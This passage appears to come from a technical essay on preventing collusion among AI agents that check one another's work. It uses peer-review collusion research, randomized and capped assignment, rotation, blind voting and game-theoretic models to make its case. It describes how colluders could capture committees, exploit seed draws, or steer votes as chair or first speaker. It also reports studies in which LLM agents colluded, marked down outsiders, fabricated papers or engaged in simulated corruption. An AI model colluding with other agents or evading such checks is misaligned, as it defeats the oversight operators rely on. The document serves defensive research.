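The computer that runs the model also publishes a commitment to the model's hidden states, the numbers it calculates internally while producing an answer. A commitment is a short code that fixes the numbers without revealing them. The verifiers recalculate the hidden states, which takes about 1% of the computing resources of the original run because they already have the full answer and can process all its words at once. They then commit to their own numbers and verdicts.

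A second random draw, made only after these commitments, determines which numbers the verifiers must reveal. If a fraction α of a verifier's numbers is wrong, the verifier passes a check of n numbers with a probability of at most (1 − α)^n. With 10% wrong and 44 checked, this bound is just under 1%.

Wang and colleagues describe the second draw in two ways. In one, the scheduler evaluates its VRF on the verifiers' commitments. In the other, the seed is just a hash of those commitments, which again gives an advantage to the last verifier to commit, because it could try slightly different versions of its numbers until it found one that would pass. In the example above, this would take about 100 attempts.

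The VRF limits the harm a dishonest scheduler can do but does not eliminate it. If the scheduler assigns roles that don't match the published proof, anyone can detect this and the scheduler loses its deposit. However, the scheduler holds the secret key, so it knows every result first and could tip off colluders. It could also submit its own requests and reword them until the draw favoured colluders, who would then collect fees for work they had not done. In Algorand, no single party has this power because each user holds their own key.

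If the verifiers reject an output, the computer that produced it can appeal to a larger, newly drawn committee. Wang and colleagues conclude from a game-theoretic analysis that this makes honest voting the only Nash equilibrium, assuming that most verifiers in the whole network are honest. The appeal corrects wrongful rejections, but when colluders capture a committee and approve a bad output, its producer has no reason to appeal. An honest verifier could still submit a zero-knowledge proof, which would let others confirm the error without repeating the calculation, but Wang and colleagues call such proofs impractical for large language models.

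In one set of tests, comparing hidden states exposed a substituted model. Of 3,584 hidden-state values from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, run on two kinds of hardware, 1,240 matched exactly. When one machine ran a compressed version of the model, only 29 did. The check works because the same model produces nearly the same values each time. It can establish which model wrote a piece of software, but a committee judging whether the software is good has no reference values to compare.

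## Limiting who may judge whom, with evidence from peer review

Drawing nine agents from the whole pool works best when any agent can judge any case. But a committee judging a cryptography library needs members that know cryptography, so the operator will want to favour suitable agents, and colluders can then try to look suitable. Academic conferences face the same problem when they match reviewers to papers. Computer scientists have found ways to limit each reviewer's chance of getting a particular paper while keeping most of the quality of the match.

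### Collusion rings

The largest computer science conferences receive tens of thousands of papers at a time, and many of their reviewers are also authors. Reviewers first bid by stating how much they would like to review each paper. A program then scores how well each reviewer fits each paper by combining the bid with an automatic comparison between the paper and the reviewer's own publications. It assigns a few reviewers to each paper to maximise the total score.

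Reviewers lose nothing by bidding for a paper, and the organisers cannot test whether their interest is genuine. Members of a collusion ring bid for one another's papers and give high scores to the ones they are assigned. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a report of such a ring at a conference of the Association for Computing Machinery. According to *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported evidence of similar coordination among reviewers for its 2027 conference. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) reproduces posts on public social platforms in which reviewers look for partners among strangers.

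Peer review resembles a pool of AI agents that check one another's work. In both, the same participants produce and judge work, each item gets only a few judges, and the organisers don't know who is colluding. Human reviewers, unlike AI agents, always remember past favours and cannot copy themselves. With three reviewers per paper, colluders need two seats to outvote the third. But one inflated score can get a borderline paper accepted, so researchers usually count the papers that get at least one colluding reviewer.

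### Capping the probability of each pairing

Jecmen and colleagues extend the usual method by capping each reviewer's probability of getting any particular paper. Their program first chooses the probabilities and then draws the assignment from them.

The first step is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly even when it is very large. Let S(r, p) be the fit of reviewer r for paper p, and x(r, p) the probability that r reviews p. The task is to

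maximise the sum of S(r, p) × x(r, p) over all reviewers and papers

subject to three conditions:

- for each reviewer, the x(r, p) add up to at most k, the largest number of papers a reviewer can take;
- for each paper, the x(r, p) add up to exactly ℓ, the number of reviews it needs;
- each x(r, p) lies between 0 and Q(r, p), the cap for that pair.

Organisers can set one cap for everyone, or set lower caps for pairs they distrust, such as former collaborators. If every cap is 1, the programme has a solution containing only zeros and ones, which is the ordinary highest-fit assignment.

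Suppose three reviewers each take one of three papers. Reviewer A has promised paper 1's author a good review. A's true fit for that paper is 0.2, but a strong bid raises A's score to 0.9.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Reviewer B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reviewer C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Without the false bid, A would get paper 2. With it, the highest-fit assignment gives paper 1 to A, paper 2 to B and paper 3 to C, for a total fit of 2.4. A can therefore be certain of getting paper 1.

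With a cap of 50%, the best solution is to toss a coin between the assignment just described and one that gives paper 3 to A, paper 1 to B and paper 2 to C, for a total of 1.4. The average total is 1.9, a loss of 21%, and A cannot get more than a 50% chance of paper 1 however high the bid. Lowering the cap to one third makes all nine pairings equally likely and reduces the average to 1.67. The cap can't go lower, because each paper needs a reviewer. By adjusting the cap, organisers can choose any point between the best fit and a uniform draw.

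A large conference has too many possible assignments to list, so the program draws one step by step. It finds a loop of reviewers and papers whose pairings are still undecided, then alternately raises and lowers the probabilities of those pairings around the loop by a random amount. It repeats this until every pairing is certain or ruled out. It chooses the random amounts so that each pairing happens with the probability the linear programme gave it.

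On data reconstructed from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a 50% cap reduced fit by 9.2% from the highest possible. This is within the 5–15% loss that Xing and Brian attribute to this work, but the loss depends on both the cap and the data. In Xing and Brian's own simulation, a 35% cap reduced honest reviewers' fit by 3.2%. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of only 0.5% on ICLR 2018 data, but with a 90% cap, which leaves a colluder almost certain to succeed. These percentages measure a matching score, and nobody knows how much worse the reviews become when that score falls by a tenth.

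A cap on each pairing offers much less protection against a group. Suppose an operator uses a 50% cap to fill a committee of nine from the pool of 100, and all 20 colluders report the highest fit. The linear programme can give 18 of them a 50% chance each, in which case colluders would take all nine seats every time. With a 20% cap, they could still hold four seats on average. Only a 9% cap brings their average down to 1.8, and that cap gives every agent the same chance, as in the uniform draw.

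Because two dishonest reviewers on a paper are much worse than one, Jecmen and colleagues also study limits on the probability that two particular reviewers get the same paper. Finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The problem becomes easy if organisers sort reviewers into groups, for example by university, and never assign two from the same group to one paper, which is a diversity quota of one seat per group. On the conference data, such a rule kept more than 90% of the highest fit.

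The cap works whatever the reviewer's motive, so it also limits torpedo reviewing, in which reviewers seek out papers they dislike to reject them. On a committee of agents, the equivalent is colluders who seek seats to block a decision.

### Banning review cycles

A collusion ring often leaves a visible pattern, in which A reviews B's paper and B reviews A's. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, 2021) defines a review cycle of length z as a sequence of z people who each review a paper by the next, with the last reviewing a paper by the first. In a cycle of length one, an author reviews their own paper. An assignment is z-cycle-free if it has no cycles of length z or less.

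Researchers found that ordinary highest-fit assignments put at least 20% of reviewers and papers in cycles of length two, in which two people review each other's papers. Most of these cycles may be innocent, since people who work on the same subject are natural reviewers for one another. Adding reviewers who were also authors increased the number of papers in cycles. An operator who uses separate AI agents to produce and check work does not need to ban such cycles, because they cannot occur.

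Finding an assignment without cycles is NP-hard even if organisers ban only cycles of lengths one and two and every reviewer can judge at most three papers. The proof translates logic puzzles that are known to be hard into assignment problems, so it concerns the worst case. Assignments for real conferences are easier to find. If each paper has few authors and many possible reviewers, a simple method that fills places one at a time always finds a solution. Banning cycles of up to four people reduced the fit between reviewers and papers by less than 4% with a fast method and less than 1% with an exact one.

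The bigger problem is that colluders can evade a ban on two-way exchanges by forming a longer ring. If A reviews B's paper, B reviews C's and C reviews A's, no two people review each other. If cycles of three are banned too, colluders can form a ring of four. Banning longer cycles also affects more honest people. In Xing and Brian's simulation, about 7% of honest reviewers belonged to a two-person cycle of bids, and 18% to a cycle of up to four.

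A ban also misses one-way favours, which the partner can return at another conference. In the same simulation, bidding gave each member of a colluding pair a 31.2% chance of getting the partner's paper. If the two chances are independent, both members succeed only about 10% of the time, and when only one does, there is no cycle to ban. The ban therefore lowered the success rate only to 25.7%.

### Combining randomness, diversity and limits on exchanges

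Cui and colleagues' method, RAMP, combines several of these measures in one linear programme. It caps each pairing's probability, x, and replaces x in the objective with x − 0.1x², so that each further increase counts for less. This tends to spread a paper's probability over several good reviewers. RAMP also rewards drawing reviewers from different regions and penalises assigning former co-authors to the same paper.

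For two reviewers who have bid for each other's papers, it subtracts

λ × (x₁ + x₂)²

where x₁ and x₂ are their probabilities of getting those papers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the sum is squared, two likely assignments cost more together than they would separately. An approximation with straight lines keeps the problem linear and cuts the running time from more than four and a half hours to 18 minutes.

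The final draw can undo some of this work. Suppose two reviewers from the same region each have a 50% chance of getting a paper. If the program draws them independently, both get it a quarter of the time. RAMP tries to link such draws by lowering one reviewer's probability as it raises the other's, so that exactly one of them gets the paper. On a synthetic conference with 20,000 papers, this change reduced the number of co-author pairs assigned to review the same paper from 199 to 26.

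The table gives the main comparison on the same synthetic conference. The exact method uses fixed rules instead of a lottery.

| Method | Fit kept | Two-way exchanges | Co-author pairs on a paper | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fit | 100% | 86 | 163 | 10 minutes |
| 90% cap only | 99.9% | 86 | 172 | 10 minutes |
| RAMP | 97.4% | 1 | 21 | 18 minutes |
| Exact method | 98.5% | 0 | 0 | 4.8 hours |

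The 90% cap alone did not reduce two-way exchanges. RAMP nearly eliminated them, although its penalty discourages exchanges without forbidding them. The penalty does not apply to rings of three, and the measurements do not cover how often a determined colluder gets the paper they want.

### What colluders gain by bidding

Conferences do not publish reviewers' bids, and nobody can rerun a real conference without its colluders. Three studies from 2026 therefore simulate conferences in which the researchers know who is colluding.

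In *CABAL*, Zhou and colleagues gave DeepSeek's V4 Flash language model the profiles of 140 real researchers and had it bid on and review 100 synthetic papers, with three reviews per paper. Of the 140 simulated reviewers, 92 were also authors. About 18 of these authors colluded in rings of two or three in some runs, and about 47 did in others. Ring members targeted only papers close to their own expertise. Each run had a counterpart without collusion that used the same papers, reviewers and assignment rules.

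Even with honest bidding, 28–30% of the targeted papers went to at least one member of the author's ring, because the members were suitable reviewers. Collusive bidding raised this to 72–77%. Ring members scored those papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers of the same papers did, which raised a paper's average score by 0.84 to 0.89 points compared with its honest counterpart. Targeted papers that no ring member reached gained almost nothing.

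The assignment rule helps explain how well the bids worked. It ranks reviewers by fit plus twice the bid. Fit is at most 1, a "High" bid counts as 1, and a "Very High" bid counts as 2. A reviewer who bids "Very High" therefore outranks one who bids "High", whatever their fit, except when a reviewer has not yet met the minimum workload. A conference that gave bids less weight would probably see a smaller effect. Zhou and colleagues suggest randomised assignment as a defence but do not test it.

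Xing and Brian simulated a larger conference, with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, using formulas instead of language models. In the simplest arrangement, two reviewers bid for each other's papers, which raised each paper's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. The strongest colluders formed rings in which each member supported only the next, hid their bids among ordinary ones and altered their profiles to match the target papers. They were assigned the intended paper 67.3% of the time. When they made up 5% of reviewers, they displaced 70 honest papers from the 1,500 accepted.

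The average true quality of the accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations, because the papers that lost their places were almost as close to the borderline as those that replaced them. *CABAL* found a similarly small change, with the correlation between review scores and a separate assessment of quality falling from about 0.80 to 0.78. An operator who watches only the average quality of accepted work could therefore miss a ring.

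Looking for suspicious bids was not much more reliable. Against pairs who hid their bids, the best of Xing and Brian's four detectors found 23% of the colluders, and nearly half of the reviewers it flagged were innocent. In *CABAL*, one method found 16 of 18 colluders but flagged 89 of the 140 reviewers. Capped assignment does not depend on detecting colluders.

### Making it harder for colluders to check on one another

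In Xing and Brian's simulation, capping each pairing at about 35% reduced the strongest colluders' success rate from 67.3% to 31.1%. Banning two-way exchanges reduced it only to 66.5%. They argue that the cap also prevents colluders from knowing whether a partner has kept a promise.

Their game has four stages. A reviewer posts an invitation, the partners exchange the numbers of their papers, each bids for the other's paper, and those who are assigned the intended paper review it. Between strangers, whoever reveals a paper number first takes a risk, because it gives the other person evidence they could pass to the organisers.

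The arrangement is also weak at the last stage. Let b be the value of receiving an inflated review, c the effort of writing a convincing one, and κ the expected punishment for writing it. If a colluder's partner inflates, the colluder gets b − c − κ by inflating too and b by reviewing honestly. If the partner reviews honestly, the colluder gets −c − κ by inflating and 0 by reviewing honestly. Honesty is better by c + κ in both cases, however valuable publication is, because the partner alone decides whether the colluder receives b. Both can foresee this, so in a single encounter neither has a reason to bid, reveal a paper number or post an invitation.

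People do post such invitations, which Xing and Brian attribute to the chance to trade favours again at future deadlines. However, bids are secret, so when a partner doesn't get the intended paper, the other colluder can't tell whether the partner's bid lost or was never made.

Colluders could end a partnership after a set number of misses in a row. If a bid succeeds 67.3% of the time, a faithful partner has a 3.5% chance of missing three times in a row. If it succeeds 31.1% of the time, the chance is 33%. To keep the risk of dropping a faithful partner below 10%, colluders have to set the limit at three misses without the cap and seven with it. But in the model, a partner who can miss more than five times without consequences does better by never bidding. With the cap, no limit is both low enough to deter cheating and high enough to keep the risk to faithful partners below 10%.

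This result is sensitive to its assumptions. Xing and Brian assume that colluders value each future round at 85% of the one before. Their formula implies that at 90%, partners could tolerate up to eight misses, so a limit of seven or eight would work even under the cap. They also had to assume how severe the punishment is and how much a colluder loses by using a bid. The uncertainty also would not affect an owner who runs both agents and can see whether each has bid.

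If the effect is real, organisers should announce the cap, as Xing and Brian recommend. Colluders who don't know about it may keep trusting partners who seem merely unlucky.

### Why a larger pool may not help

In the third simulation, reviewers' decisions affect later conferences. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from recent rules that tie the right to submit or review to an author's record. Under such rules, a low score can hurt a competitor for years. Every agent in the study is both an author and a reviewer, and over many rounds agents can help allies ("collusion") or mark down competitors ("sabotage"). The study covers 6,660 simulated conferences with agents that follow formulas and 90 with language models.

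Suppose an author has m allies in a pool of A reviewers, including the author, and each paper gets R reviewers by random draw. The expected number of allies among them is

E = Rm / (A − 1)

If E is the expected number of allies among a paper's reviewers, the probability that at least one reviewer is an ally lies between 1 − e^(−E) and E. When E is small, doubling the pool roughly halves this probability. For a ring of 20 in a pool of 10,000 with four reviewers per paper, E is 0.0076. In the simulation, collusion got only 0.243% of such a ring's papers accepted.

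Protection is far weaker in the pool of 100 agents with 20 colluders. A colluder's four random reviewers include an average of 0.77 allies (E = 0.77), and they include at least one ally 58% of the time.

Bidding removes the protection of a large pool. If organisers grant each ally's bid with probability π before filling the other places at random, the chance that a paper gets at least one ally is no lower than

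1 − (1 − π)^m

and A does not appear in the formula. With π at 10%, an ally reached 87% of the papers of the ring of 20, and collusion got 42.7% of them accepted. With π at 30%, the figure was 71.0%. This assumes that all 19 allies bid for every paper by a member. A pair of strangers would achieve far less.

To keep allies from being assigned to more than 10% of such a ring's papers, organisers would have to grant each bid with a probability of at most 0.55%. Li and colleagues point out that a cap on each pairing could enforce this. However, a paper that needs four reviews would then need more than 700 potential reviewers, because its assignment probabilities must add up to four. A large conference might find that many for a broad topic but not for a narrow one. The caps of 35% and 50% in the other studies are far too high to stop a ring of this size.

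The harm to overall quality also grows with the number of colluders. When a fifth of the agents colluded in rings of five, the total quality of accepted papers fell by at most about 0.3%. When agents in areas of 100 could form unlimited alliances, each allied with half of its area, and total quality fell by 35%. Detection flagged about 324 pairs per run but did not restore the lost quality.

### What language-model reviewers add

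Each of the 90 conferences run with language models had 50 agents, including two rings of five, and lasted ten rounds. Most runs used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the rest used Qwen3.7-Flash. Ring members usually gave allies the top score when they could. They also marked down outsiders more often than other reviewers did. Under the simplest submission rule, DeepSeek ring members did so at 75% of opportunities, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. For Qwen, the figures were 30% and 13%.

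A ring that wants to maximise its members' joint success has a reason to mark down outsiders, so in some runs Li and colleagues told ring members to count only their own papers. The DeepSeek members still marked down outsiders 39% of the time, compared with 12% for the others, and the Qwen members 26%, compared with 15%. Formula-driven agents with the same goal showed no such difference. Li and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as in-group bias, but the instructions may also have contributed, since they still named the alliance and listed the allies' papers.

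All three studies found that rings can gain from bidding while overall quality barely changes, at least when colluders are few. Each study assumes how colluders bid and how much those bids count, so the three are not independent observations of real conduct. *CABAL* also leaves out the discussions among reviewers at real conferences, where an honest reviewer might challenge an inflated score.

The language models behaved too differently from one another to represent people. DeepSeek authors fabricated fewer than 1% of their papers, whereas Qwen authors fabricated more than half. The possibility of sabotage lowered the total quality of accepted papers among the formula-driven agents but raised it by 8.4% in the DeepSeek conferences. It may have risen because DeepSeek authors submitted papers more often when sabotage was possible.

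The language-model runs are more direct evidence about AI agents. In *CABAL* and in Li and colleagues' fixed rings, the researchers told the agents who their partners were and what they could do for them, and in most cases the agents carried out the collusion arranged for them. In four further sets of DeepSeek runs, agents could choose their own allies. They accepted about 20% of proposals and kept 69–93% of their agreements, but the rules had already presented alliances as an option.

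## Assigning and rotating roles inside a group

The capture formula counts votes, so it treats all nine seats on a committee as equal, but some members have more influence than others. A leader writes the proposal that the rest vote on, a checker can stop work or let it through, and a chair steers and summarises the discussion. Even a member that speaks first may influence everyone who speaks afterwards.

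If the holder of a role can decide alone and the operator fills that role by lot from the pool of 100, a colluder gets it 20% of the time. Colluders win a majority of nine seats in only 1.5% of draws, so such a role removes most of the committee's protection. Weaker roles do less damage. Suppose the operator picks the chair at random from the nine members, and a colluding chair can persuade one honest member to vote with the colluders. The colluders then need four seats instead of five when one of them is chair, which raises their overall probability of controlling the decision to 4.2%. If a colluding chair can persuade two honest members, the probability is 10.2%.

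Rotating a role spreads risk as redrawing a committee does. With one permanent leader, there is a 20% chance that a colluder leads all 100 decisions. With a new random leader each time, colluders lead 20 of the 100 on average, but they rarely keep the role for long. If the draws are independent, the chance that a given three leaders in a row are all colluders is 0.8%.

Rotating the leader in a fixed order lets colluders predict when one of them will lead. Since 88% of committees have at least one colluder, an agent with faulty software to submit would usually wait at most eight turns for an ally to lead. The operator can prevent this by choosing the leader at random after the software arrives.

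### Leaders and leaderless agreement

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, criticise two systems that depend on leaders. In computer science, "Byzantine" describes participants that may misbehave in any way, including by colluding. In BlockAgents, the agents that judge answers race to assemble a record of their assessments, and the fastest becomes leader. It stays leader through several rounds of debate, and the group replaces it only if it fails to win a majority. Trusted MultiLLMN changes its leader every round and requires two thirds of the votes, weighted by reputation.

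A colluding leader can delay either system by making proposals that the others reject. Each failed round takes a lot of computation because the members have to run their language models again. Jo and Park simulated the worst case, in which malicious agents lead one after another, and the delay grew almost in proportion to their number. Drawing leaders at random makes that case rare. In the running example, an average of 0.25 colluders lead before the first honest agent does, so they add a quarter of a round to the average decision, or three quarters if each leader gets three rounds. But over 100 decisions, there is a 55% chance that at least one starts with three colluding leaders in a row.

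A colluding leader can also do harm without breaking any rule, by proposing a mediocre answer that wins the vote. Suppose each member votes for any proposal at least as good as its own answer. On a committee of nine with majority rule, even the fifth-best answer passes, with votes from its author and the four members whose answers are worse. A two-thirds rule raises the standard only to the fourth-best answer.

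Jo and Park's alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Worker agents answer the user's question independently, and separate evaluator agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as logical consistency. The evaluators share their scores with one another, and each combines them using the geometric median, which limits the influence of extreme scores. The answer with the highest combined score wins. Every evaluator applies the same formula to the same scores and replies to the user directly, so no single evaluator can change the outcome before it reaches the user.

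On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, DecentLLMs chose the right answer to 71. Jo and Park give scores of 64 for systems in which a leader's proposed answer needs two thirds of the votes and 50 for those in which it needs a majority. The comparison favours DecentLLMs because Jo and Park did not run the rival systems, but assumed that their leaders always proposed the worst answer that could pass, which a colluder might do but an honest leader would not. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach agreement however many malicious agents took part.

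Jo and Park also tested scripted colluders. Malicious workers put advertisements into their answers and changed some of the numbers, and malicious evaluators gave those answers full marks and all others zero. In a test on one question with eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer when they added six malicious evaluators. It failed with seven, although honest evaluators were still in the majority. This is probably because the seven submitted identical scores, which all pulled the median in the same direction, while the honest evaluators disagreed, so the effects of their scores partly cancelled out. If colluders could also make a committee of nine fail with one seat fewer than a majority, they would need only four seats, which they get in 7.6% of draws.

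The colluders would probably have done better with wrong but plausible answers than with advertisements, because they would have needed fewer allies among the evaluators. The honest evaluators easily recognised the advertisements but had trouble with ordinary mistakes. They gave one wrong answer a combined score of 83.0 out of 100, ahead of two correct answers that scored 80.4 and 55.6.

Some groups elect a leader, which rewards agents that can organise a bloc. If the 80 honest agents in the pool split their votes evenly among five candidates, each gets 16, and the 20 colluders win by all voting for their own candidate. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a transcript of a leader election in which agents campaigned by model family. By the ninth round, a coalition led by Qwen models and a bloc of GPT models were still deadlocked, and one agent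 was urging another to withdraw. The experimenters had told some agents the wrong model family. A single transcript does not show how often this happens, but choosing the leader by lot would remove the reason to campaign.

### Separating authors from checkers

If 20 of 100 agents are colluders and the operator randomly draws an author and a different agent as checker, the probability that both are colluders is 20/100 × 19/99, or 3.8%. If authors could choose their own checkers, the probability would be 20%, because every colluding author could pick an ally. If two randomly drawn checkers must both approve, the probability that the author and both checkers are colluders is 0.7%.

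Over 100 pieces of software, these risks add up to a 98% chance that at least one piece has both a colluding author and a colluding checker. With two checkers per piece, the chance that colluders fill all three roles on at least one piece is 51%. But the second checker also gives colluders more opportunities to obstruct honest authors. The share of all draws in which an honest author faces at least one colluding checker rises from 16% to 29%.

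The operator can also divide the checking itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that when one model gathered the facts, weighed them favourably, weighed them critically and gave a verdict in a single pass, it consistently leaned towards the favourable view. The paper proposes a separate role for each job. An examiner records facts about the software being judged, such as whether it handles errors and has tests, but may not comment on its quality. A challenger then argues against the software. If the challenger's case includes a verified critical fault, a fixed rule caps the score.

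The proposal targets lenient judges, but a fixed cap would also stop a colluding judge from ignoring a proven fault. A colluding examiner could still leave the fault out of the record. If all the roles run on one model with different prompts, separating them also doesn't help with faults that the model cannot detect.

### The influence of a chair

Evidence about chairs comes from *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), a study of unstable decisions in committees of five agents. The agents discussed policy questions for 20 rounds, and in each round they stated how strongly they favoured each of the question's three options. In some committees the agents had roles. One was the Chair, whose main job was to draw the arguments together, and the others were responsible for welfare, rights, equity and security.

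The researchers ran each discussion about 20 times with the same settings and measured how much the committee's average preferences differed between runs. On one health question, with five copies of the same model and no roles, this difference grew by 2.2% per round, or about 1.5-fold between the third round and the last. Giving the agents roles raised the growth to 5.6% per round, or 2.5-fold over the same rounds. The difference grew fivefold when the committee mixed models without assigning roles, and close to 2.4-fold when it had both mixed models and roles.

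Removing the Chair role slowed the divergence more than removing any other role. The estimated effect was in the same direction on all five questions tested, but the evidence was strong on only two. Discussions also diverged more slowly, on all four questions tested, when the agents could see only the last three arguments instead of the last 15. Both results suggest that small differences grow when a committee keeps returning to its own earlier arguments, and a chair who summarizes them may speed this up.

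The experiment suggests that a dishonest chair might be able to steer a decision with only a small push early in the discussion. It does not measure how far such a chair could steer it, because these committees had no colluders.

The agent that writes up the case may have similar power even without a vote. In a second experiment, Shimao and colleagues used a small model under settings that made repeated runs identical. When they changed the question's wording or formatting but not its meaning, the committee often reached a different decision. A colluder with access to the same models could run the discussion beforehand with many wordings and submit the one that gave the result it wanted. Using a standard template for every case would limit its choice of wording.

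### Speaking order and blind voting

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested debates among three agents, two running a weaker model and one running a stronger model. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. The researchers tested ten combinations of models on the same questions, both with the stronger agent speaking first and with it speaking last. When the stronger agent spoke last, it had much less influence on the result, and the groups gave fewer correct answers.

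Xu and colleagues measured influence by taking questions on which the stronger and weaker models gave different answers when working alone, and counting whose answer the group adopted. The first speaker has an advantage because it is the only agent that answers before reading anyone else's answer. In further tests, prompting the stronger agent to be less agreeable restored some of the influence it had lost by speaking last. A colluder that has already decided how to vote would have the advantage of being less agreeable without such a prompt.

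Other experiments suggest that the first speaker's influence is smaller or fades. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that agents in a debate ended with the option they had started with in 92.2–96.6% of cases. The first speaker may still have a strong influence, because an agent that reads another's answer before giving its own can be influenced without changing its stated position. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the opening rounds tended to lean towards whichever partisan spoke first, but this lean had largely disappeared by the closing remarks. A committee that votes after one round may therefore be more influenced by its first speaker than one that discusses a case at length.

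Coming later can be an advantage. Xu and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which agents wrote their views independently and then read them all together, and the views placed later in the text had more influence. In that arrangement, whoever compiles the text can choose which views get the more influential positions.

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) tested a role with even more control over the discussion. Three agents forecast how world events would affect US inflation, and a judge model ranked them after the first round. The ranking influenced the speaking order in the second round, and the lowest-ranked agent had to stay silent. The agents' forecasts converged significantly more than in debates with a shuffled order, though the missing forecast may explain part of the difference. Zargari Marandi did not measure the forecasts'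 accuracy. A colluding judge could use the same powers to silence an honest member, a risk that shuffling the order avoids because it needs no judge.

None of these debate experiments included colluders. They tested agents that make mistakes or give in to others, and the best-known official advice on the subject has the same focus. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute recommend blind voting, in which agents give their first answers without seeing anyone else's, and varying the order in which agents contribute. Both are meant to prevent false consensus, where agents talk one another into the same wrong conclusion. The report's separate controls for collusion rely mainly on restricting and monitoring what agents send one another. They do not include blind voting, varied speaking order, rotation or random assignment.

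Blind voting should still help against colluders, because a chair or first speaker can't sway honest members if the votes are final. In the example of the persuasive chair, the risk falls from 10.2% back to 1.5%. It can't fall further, because colluders who agreed on their votes beforehand don't need to see one another's.

The drawback of a blind vote is that an honest member who has found a bug cannot warn the others. The operator can allow a discussion and a second vote afterwards, but this gives colluders another chance to persuade honest members. If the operator keeps both sets of votes, they can at least see when a discussion reversed the result, and a human can then review the case.

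### How authority is divided

An operator can also divide authority among many agents. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) compares three structures for simulated governments in which each agent runs an institution such as the treasury or parliament. The structures are named after political systems but are not intended as models of real countries. The "communist" version concentrates power in a central executive. The "socialist" one has an elected parliament and gives labour organisations a formal role, and the "federal" one separates the executive, legislature and courts.

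Another language model checked the transcripts for 14 kinds of corruption, including bribery, falsified records and collusion over public contracts. On a sample of 200 passages, human reviewers agreed with 82% of its findings, and it found 74% of the passages they considered corrupt. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one finding serious enough to count.

| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
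|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, except for models that break the rules almost everywhere. The figures only weakly support this. Under the "socialist" structure, the rates range from 10% to 100% depending on the model, a wider range than any one model shows across the three structures. Each percentage also comes from only eight to 12 runs. For GPT-5 mini, the 95% confidence intervals under the "socialist" structure (7–65%) and the "federal" one (43–95%) overlap.

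The results also don't show that dividing power is enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules twice as often under the "federal" structure, which has separate branches, as under the centralised one. The structures also differ in ways unrelated to checks on power. The "federal" government had 28 agents and the "communist" one had 21, and a run with more agents may produce more text that could contain a violation.

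The study bears on collusion only indirectly. The researchers did not plant any colluders or report collusion separately from other kinds of corruption. They say that light safeguards helped in some settings, but they had not yet run tests to isolate the effect of each one, such as blocking private messages or adding a charter that forbids collusion. They did not test rotation either, so it is unknown whether moving agents between institutions would have lowered the rates of corruption.

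## Why regular rotation weakens lasting arrangements, and when it does not

The prospect of later favours keeps colluders from betraying one another, and rotation weakens collusion by removing that prospect. How often an operator has to rotate agents depends on what the agents gain from colluding and from betrayal, and on whether they can meet again.

### How long a partnership must last

Suppose two agents meet once per round and trade favours. Each gains g per round as long as both keep to the arrangement. An agent that accepts a favour without returning it gains an extra d in that round, but its partner never colludes with it again. After each round, the two meet again with probability p. Each agent values a gain in the next round at δ times the same gain now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1.

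An agent that keeps to the arrangement expects g now, δpg from the next round, (δp)²g from the one after, and so on. The total is

g + δpg + (δp)²g + … = g / (1 − δp)

Betrayal brings g + d once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the arrangement is therefore at least as good if

g / (1 − δp) ≥ g + d

which rearranges to

δp ≥ d / (g + d)

If δp is below this value, each agent does better by betraying the other. Both can foresee the betrayal, so neither has a reason to offer the first favour.

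If betrayal doubles an agent's gain for one round, so that d equals g, and the discount factor δ is 0.95, collusion lasts only if the agents have at least a 52.6% chance of meeting again. A partnership that continues with probability p lasts 1 / (1 − p) rounds on average, so collusion fails once the average partnership is shorter than about 2.1 rounds. The table gives the limits for other values of d at the same discount factor.

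| Extra gain from betrayal | Lowest chance of meeting again | Shortest average partnership |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of g | 21% | 1.3 rounds |
| Equal to g | 53% | 2.1 rounds |
| Three times g | 79% | 4.8 rounds |
| Nine times g | 95% | 19 rounds |

Slow rotation breaks only arrangements in which betrayal is very tempting. If the operator separates partners every ten rounds on average, d must be more than 5.9 times g for collusion to fail. An operator who prefers to keep partners together that long can make betrayal more tempting by rewarding agents that report a partner. If d equals g, a reward of more than 4.9 times g would be enough.

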